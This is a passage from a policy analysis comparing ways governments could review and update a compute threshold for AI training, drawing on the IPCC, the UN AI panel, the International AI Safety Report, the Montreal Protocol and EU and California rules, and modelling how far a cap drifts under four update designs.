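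The Panel could have voted on the timetable, because its Principles refer procedural questions to the WMO's General Regulations if consensus proves impossible, and those regulations allow a vote. It has not done so, perhaps because the losing side would still take part in line-by-line approval and could make every later session worse.

### Why delay loosens a threshold

If AR7 is late, governments will go into the stocktake with AR6, which is old but still broadly correct. A compute threshold, by contrast, becomes more outdated every month as algorithms improve. In the 38 months between the Istanbul and Singapore sessions, a threshold would become about 32 times too high if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, and about 290 times too high if it grew sixfold each year.

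When a threshold should fall, delay favours those who want it to stay high. Suppose a company plans a training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the threshold should fall within a year from 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24. To keep the run under the threshold, the company's government only has to prevent a decision for that year. It can request a longer review, a better translation or one more meeting, all of which may be reasonable, without having to dispute the efficiency estimate or ask for an exemption.

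If a government asks for six more months to study the evidence, the others could test its sincerity by offering the time together with a temporary reduction in the threshold. A sincere government would lose little by accepting, since the reduction would lapse if the evidence did not support it. A government that refused would probably care more about keeping the current threshold than about studying the evidence.

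If governments want the rule to cover only the few most advanced models, the threshold should rise over time. Delay leaves it too low, which favours governments that want broad coverage.

The AR7 dispute also shows that disagreement can stall a review body's timetable even when nobody disputes its findings, since governments in Addis Ababa were not discussing any scientific text. If a threshold review body had to agree on dates by consensus, any government could block a new threshold before the experts had calculated it. A yearly budget would give governments another way to block it. The founding agreement should therefore fix the dates of the reviews, fund several of them in advance, and specify what happens to the threshold if governments miss a date.

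### Speed and the poorer countries

Whatever their motives, the governments that want AR7 later have a serious argument that fast reviews suit countries with large ministries. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that some members with limited resources skipped the Bangkok session because the timetable was not on the provisional agenda, while others came without a mandate to negotiate it. A threshold review body that called meetings at short notice would exclude the same countries, and a threshold adopted in their absence would have less authority with them.

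Not all poorer countries want a slower process, however. The least developed countries and the small island states mostly support 2028, although they have some of the smallest delegations. They have decided that late science would harm them more than hurried reviewing. Delay can also exclude them, as it did in Addis Ababa, where their delegates had to leave before the meeting ended. Holding six sessions on one question also requires officials who have other work to travel six times.

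Much of the burden of reviewing IPCC reports comes from their length. At twenty pages an hour, a reviewer would need 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, to read a 3,000-page volume. A fifty-page threshold review would take two and a half hours. Even if reviews took place twice a year with a shorter comment period, an official would have far more time per page than the IPCC allows. The text would be technical, though, and a ministry without an AI specialist might need help from a regional body or a university to understand it.

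More travel funding would also help. In Addis Ababa, governments discussed paying for two delegates from each developing country instead of one, which the IPCC's secretariat thought could raise the cost of completing AR7 by up to a quarter. They did not adopt the proposal, because they had not agreed on the budget or the schedule. A second delegate would matter most in a session with parallel meetings. For a short review, fixed dates announced a year ahead might help more, since ministries could plan for them and combine the trip with other travel.

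The body could also update the threshold every six months by a fixed method and review the method itself about every three years. The reviews would address questions such as which abilities to track, which languages to test and how to count compute, with the eight-week comment periods that the IPCC gives its drafts. Poorer countries have most to contribute to those questions and would have time to answer them. The drawback is that a flaw in the method could distort the threshold for up to three years. To limit the damage, a small number of governments, perhaps ten, should be able to call an early review while the half-yearly updates continue.

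## Giving governments a say without line-by-line approval

Governments can influence a scientific assessment without negotiating every sentence. They can help choose the experts, comment on drafts, vote on how to respond to the findings, or keep a right to object. The UN AI panel, the International AI Safety Report and the treaty that protects the ozone layer use some of these methods, as do the procedures for updating the AI thresholds in the EU and California.

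### The UN AI panel

Before governments founded the UN AI panel, they disagreed about how much control to keep over it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had advised the UN to involve member states deeply, as the IPCC does, so that the findings would carry political weight, though it warned that including more people slows the work. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, an early draft of the founding resolution included a "Plenary on AI", where governments would have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give input. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke recalls that the developing countries he represented wanted at least a loose link to governments, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

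The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) suggested a compromise, with an advisory council of 40 member states alongside the experts. The council could change the wording of the annual report if two-thirds agreed to each amendment, and governments that still disagreed could add footnotes. If all 40 voted, an amendment would need 27 votes, so a single government could not insert a phrase or hold up the text until others accepted it.

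The final resolution includes neither the plenary nor the council. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. They synthesise existing research in a yearly non-prescriptive report and can add shorter briefs on subjects they choose. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI.

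More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied during a five-week open call in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications. Secretary-General Guterres announced his list of forty on 4 February 2026, the General Assembly voted to appoint them, and their terms began on 12 February, according to IISD.

The UN approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and 72 member states did not vote. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the panel's Russian member. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and complained that the selection had not been transparent.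 Two Americans nevertheless serve on the panel.

Governments have no formal role in drafting or approving the text. The resolution does not provide for them to review a draft, and the United Nations states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". They can give their views when the co-chairs brief the General Assembly, up to twice a year. The first briefing was on 19 June 2026, twelve days before the preliminary report came out. According to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the EU asked for the main conclusions in more detail and Pakistan wanted to know the report's likely scope, so governments do not seem to have seen a draft by then.

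Several governments wanted the panel to go further than its mandate allows. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", and Kenya and the Philippines hoped it would. India, by contrast, wanted the panel to keep strictly to its mandate and give equal attention to AI's benefits. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, replied that it would make no recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it.

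The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its members were appointed. The members divided into seven working groups and met in person only once during the drafting, in Madrid in April. They also had a head start because, as Ressa told governments, the panel relied on the International AI Safety Report's synthesis of the evidence. The next annual report is due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

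The panel let each member sign off on the full text or have a disagreement recorded at the end, so that no one member could hold up the report, and nobody recorded a disagreement. Ressa warned that forty scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and described the result as the minimum of their concern. According to The National, she told reporters that findings had needed a broad scientific consensus. Excluding governments therefore did not remove the pressure towards caution that critics blame on line-by-line approval.

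In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel's report for smoothing over disagreement. They wanted the panel to present competing views and use calibrated language, as the IPCC does, and found it unclear whether governments filter its output. The resolution settles that question for the text, but governments can influence the panel in other ways. Germany, Japan and Spain help fund the panel, and Tucker and colleagues note that it has not published the amounts or conditions. The General Assembly can also rewrite the panel's terms at a review in its 82nd session, which begins in 2027, and must fill all forty seats again in early 2029.

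The panel could publish a brief on algorithmic efficiency every few months. But it could not recommend a threshold, and a government that never agreed to the brief could ignore it without contradicting itself.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have more input into the text of the International AI Safety Report, though they do not control it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules for the first two versions. Under those rules, the chair appoints the writers and makes the final decision on the report's scope and wording. Each participating government nominates one person to an advisory panel, which meets at least twice and comments on drafts. If the chair cannot get the nominees to agree, he decides. A nominee who still disagrees with the near-final version can have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

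The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024) has a section for dissenting views. Ireland's nominee used it to object that the report's language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. His objection took up part of a page and did not delay publication. Under the IPCC's line-by-line approval, the authors would have had to negotiate the wording with him.

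The American nominee worked at the Commerce Department, the British nominee was the government's chief scientific adviser, and many others were professors. Nominees are also supposed to promote the findings at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. This may help a report reach ministers, but it commits them to little, because the interim version carries a disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of any government that supported it.

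Bengio's team produced the interim version in six months. The first full report followed in January 2025, slightly later than planned, and the second in February 2026, a year after planning for it began. The team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up with events. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relied on a 2024 study for algorithmic progress. Publishing faster keeps a threshold current only if someone also produces new measurements.

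For the 2026 edition, 29 countries nominated advisers, one fewer than for the interim report. Bengio confirmed when it came out that the United States had declined to back it. This did not delay publication, because the chair did not need any government to approve the text. Britain still provides the secretariat and has agreed to continue until the participating countries find a permanent international home for the report, according to the UK government (2025). Until then, the project depends heavily on British money and its chair's reputation.

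### How the ozone treaty changes its limits

Unlike either of these AI bodies, the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a process for turning evidence into binding numerical limits. Its parties must assess the treaty's controls at least every four years, with help from expert panels that they convene at least a year beforehand. The panels cover atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss, and technology and economics. Governments can put questions to the panels and nominate people for the technology panel, but the experts settle the wording of their own reports, and governments then negotiate the limits.

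Article 2 of the protocol lets the parties tighten limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, without each country ratifying the change. The treaty calls this an adjustment. All parties must receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. They must seek consensus first, but if every effort fails, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the adjustment. That majority must include more than half of the developing countries voting and more than half of the others. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted against it. Unless the parties choose another date, it takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary, the UN Secretary-General, notifies them.

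| Adopted | Main change | In force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | End production of the main CFCs by 2000 instead of halving it | March 1991 | 8 months |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Bring that date forward to 1996 for developed countries | September 1993 | 10 months |
| Montreal, September 2007 | Bring developing countries' phase-out of HCFCs forward from 2040 to 2030 | May 2008 | 8 months |

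CFCs were common in refrigerators and spray cans, and HCFCs are less harmful substitutes. Governments circulated proposals for the 2007 adjustment in March and agreed on it in September. It became binding on 14 May 2008, fourteen months after the proposals. The first tighter limit for developed countries applied in 2010, and developing countries had to freeze HCFC use in 2013 instead of 2016. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, a compute threshold would become eight times too high in those fourteen months alone.

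The parties have never needed to vote, but the option probably makes consensus easier, because a government that refuses every compromise may end up with a limit it didn't help shape. IPCC governments have no comparable reason to compromise.

The 1987 version of the voting rule required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the chemicals, which gave large users a lot of power. An amendment agreed in 1990 replaced this requirement with separate majorities of developing and other countries. Under a rule like the 1987 one but based on computing power, the United States could block any change on its own.

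The ozone treaty also had advantages that a compute treaty would lack. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, a fund paid developing countries' extra costs, and parties restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. A company that wants to train a larger model has no obvious substitute for compute. But the treaty's schedule of cuts would be easy to copy. Each cut takes effect on its date unless the parties agree to change it, so the planned cuts go ahead even if a meeting deadlocks.

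### Threshold updates in the EU and California

Before the European Commission adopts a delegated act that changes the 10^25 FLOP threshold, it must consult experts named by the member states. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, and Parliament then have three to six months to object.

Parliament can block the act with a majority of all its members (361 of 720). The Council can block it with a qualified majority, which is more than half of the governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, where the developer Mistral is based, could not by itself block a lower threshold. Neither institution can change the threshold, so a government cannot trade its consent for a slightly higher one at the last minute, though it can still lobby the Commission beforehand. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

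This procedure is fairly quick once it starts, but the AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission to use it. The threshold was still unchanged two years after the Act entered into force. Over that time, a sixfold yearly gain would make it 36 times too high.

Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and the developers it covers. The legislature decides whether to make the changes. The department must consider scientific literature, international standards and comments from companies and academics. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this.

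The legislature can adopt the recommendations, change them or do nothing. If it passed an ordinary bill during 2027, the new definition would take effect in January 2028, a year after the first recommendation. The department's task is also clearer than the Commission's. It should keep the definition aimed at frontier AI models, so it might well recommend a higher compute threshold as companies build larger models.

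### One cap under four designs

Suppose governments ban training above 10^25 FLOP, the cap is set correctly when it takes effect, and algorithmic efficiency then improves sixfold a year. The cap should fall to 1.7 × 10^24 after one year, 2.8 × 10^23 after two and 4.6 × 10^22 after three.

The table shows how far the cap would be above the right level under four designs, with two versions of IPCC approval. It assumes that experts measure the gain correctly and do not project it forward. It also assumes that a permanent team can finish a review in five months, including six weeks for governments to comment and meet. Where governments do not approve the text, two weeks for publication replace those six weeks.

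| Design | From newest evidence to new cap | Time until the next cap | Times too high at the start | Times too high at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full IPCC approval, at the pace of the cities report | 11 months | 31 months | 5.2 | 530 |
| Full IPCC approval, short review every year | 5 months | 12 months | 2.1 | 13 |
| Governments approve the method once and experts apply it | 4 months | 6 months | 1.8 | 4.5 |
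| The experts' number binds unless a set majority objects within three months | 7 months | 6 months | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| Sixfold yearly decline, in half-yearly steps, if governments decide nothing | None | 6 months | 1.0 | 2.4 |

#### Full IPCC approval

The short yearly review does much better than a review at the pace of the cities report, as long as governments agree every time. If they fail to agree at one session, the cap is 76 times too high by the time the next session can replace it.

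When governments agree, this design produces the strongest commitment of the four, because each has publicly accepted the number. Its credibility is more doubtful, because the most reluctant government could hold out for a higher cap or keep the old one in place.

#### Governments approve the method once

Governments could use line-by-line approval for the method of setting the compute cap instead of for the cap itself. They would agree on which abilities to track, how to count compute, which data to accept and which percentile of the experts' range to use. Experts would then apply the method twice a year, and each result would become the cap without another meeting.

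Outsiders could rerun the public part of the calculation, which makes the number more credible than a negotiated one. A government could no longer ask for a slightly higher number because a domestic company had planned a training run. But it would know this when it negotiated the method, and would probably test each proposed formula on its own companies first. The initial negotiation could take as long as an IPCC report, so governments should finish it before the cap takes effect.

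This design can fail even if everyone follows the rules. If AI models stop improving on the tests the method uses but keep getting better at planning cyberattacks, the method might measure a threefold yearly gain when the relevant gain is sixfold. After two years the cap would be four times too high, even before counting the effect of the usual delay. The experts might know this and still have to publish the wrong number. They should be able to attach a public warning that obliges governments to reopen the method.

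Acceptance may also weaken over time. A government elected five years later could say it never agreed to a formula that now restricts its universities, and some constitutions limit how far a legislature may let an outside body change legal duties. One safeguard would be to require a vote on unusually large changes. With a sixfold yearly gain, the normal half-yearly change is about 2.4-fold, so governments might leave any change up to fourfold to the experts.

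#### The experts' number binds unless a majority objects

Here governments see each number before it takes effect, as they do in the EU. The three-month wait makes the cap somewhat more outdated, but governments that had a real chance to object will find it harder to complain later.

The outcome depends heavily on how many countries must object to block a change. Suppose 30 countries have joined and 12 of them oppose a cut to the threshold because it would cover their universities. Under consensus, any one of the 12 could stop it. If blocking the cut takes a simple majority, they are four votes short, and if it takes two-thirds, they are eight short. The cut goes ahead in both cases, although two-fifths of the members opposed it.

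A head count works badly if the United States and China are among the 12, because the cap has little effect unless they enforce it. The treaty could borrow the ozone rule's separate groups and let an objection succeed if most of the countries with leading developers support it. If only the United States and China belonged to that group, an objection would need the support of both. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, either one can stop a change alone. The United States seems unlikely to join a treaty on these terms, given that it voted against a UN panel that can only write reports.

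The experts' number should be fairly credible, because governments can reject it but cannot edit it. But experts may start to guess what the majority will tolerate. If they expect governments to reject 1.7 × 10^24, they may publish 3 × 10^24 and find scientific reasons for it afterwards. Publishing the calculation and each expert's own estimate would make this easier to spot.

A successful objection also leaves the old cap in force, which many objectors will want. The treaty should therefore require objectors to propose another number within the experts' published range and win a vote on it. If they cannot, the treaty needs another rule for setting the cap.

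#### A preset decline if governments decide nothing

Governments could write a schedule for lowering the cap into the treaty, as the ozone negotiators did for their cuts. Developers would know the limits years in advance, and nobody could loosen the cap by prolonging a meeting. A government that wanted a higher cap would have to persuade the others.

This would shift the power to obstruct to governments that want strict limits. If algorithmic progress slowed, they could refuse to correct the schedule and let the cap keep falling. At sixfold a year, the cap would drop from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP in just under four years, low enough to ban very small projects. The treaty would need a floor below which the cap could not fall without a new decision.

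The schedule also depends on an accurate forecast. If it assumed a sixfold gain each year and the true gain were threefold, the cap would be eight times too low after three years and would ban many harmless projects. If the true gain were sixteenfold, the cap would be 19 times too high. Scientists would have little reason to defend a number that did not reflect anything they had learned since the treaty was signed. A government might sign because the first cuts looked painless, then leave when later cuts affected its own companies.

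#### Using the preset decline as a fallback

A preset decline works better as a fallback for the objection rule than as the main way to set the cap. The experts' number would normally apply. If a majority of governments rejected it and could not agree on another, or if the experts failed to deliver one, the cap would fall by a modest preset rate until the next review.

A threefold yearly rate would be a reasonable choice. If governments were deadlocked for the first three years, the cap would fall from 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. With a true gain of sixfold a year, it would then be eight times too high, compared with 216 times if it had not changed. If the true gain were only 1.6-fold a year, close to the lowest published estimate, the cap would be about seven times too low. The fallback therefore keeps the error under a factor of ten across a fairly wide range of estimates, although a sixteenfold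 gain would still leave the cap about 150 times too high.

Governments would also have a reason to settle. Those that wanted a higher cap could not get one by waiting, and those that feared a faster gain could not rely on the modest decline to protect them. A government that expected exactly a threefold gain would be content with the deadlock, but would lose little by accepting the experts' number.
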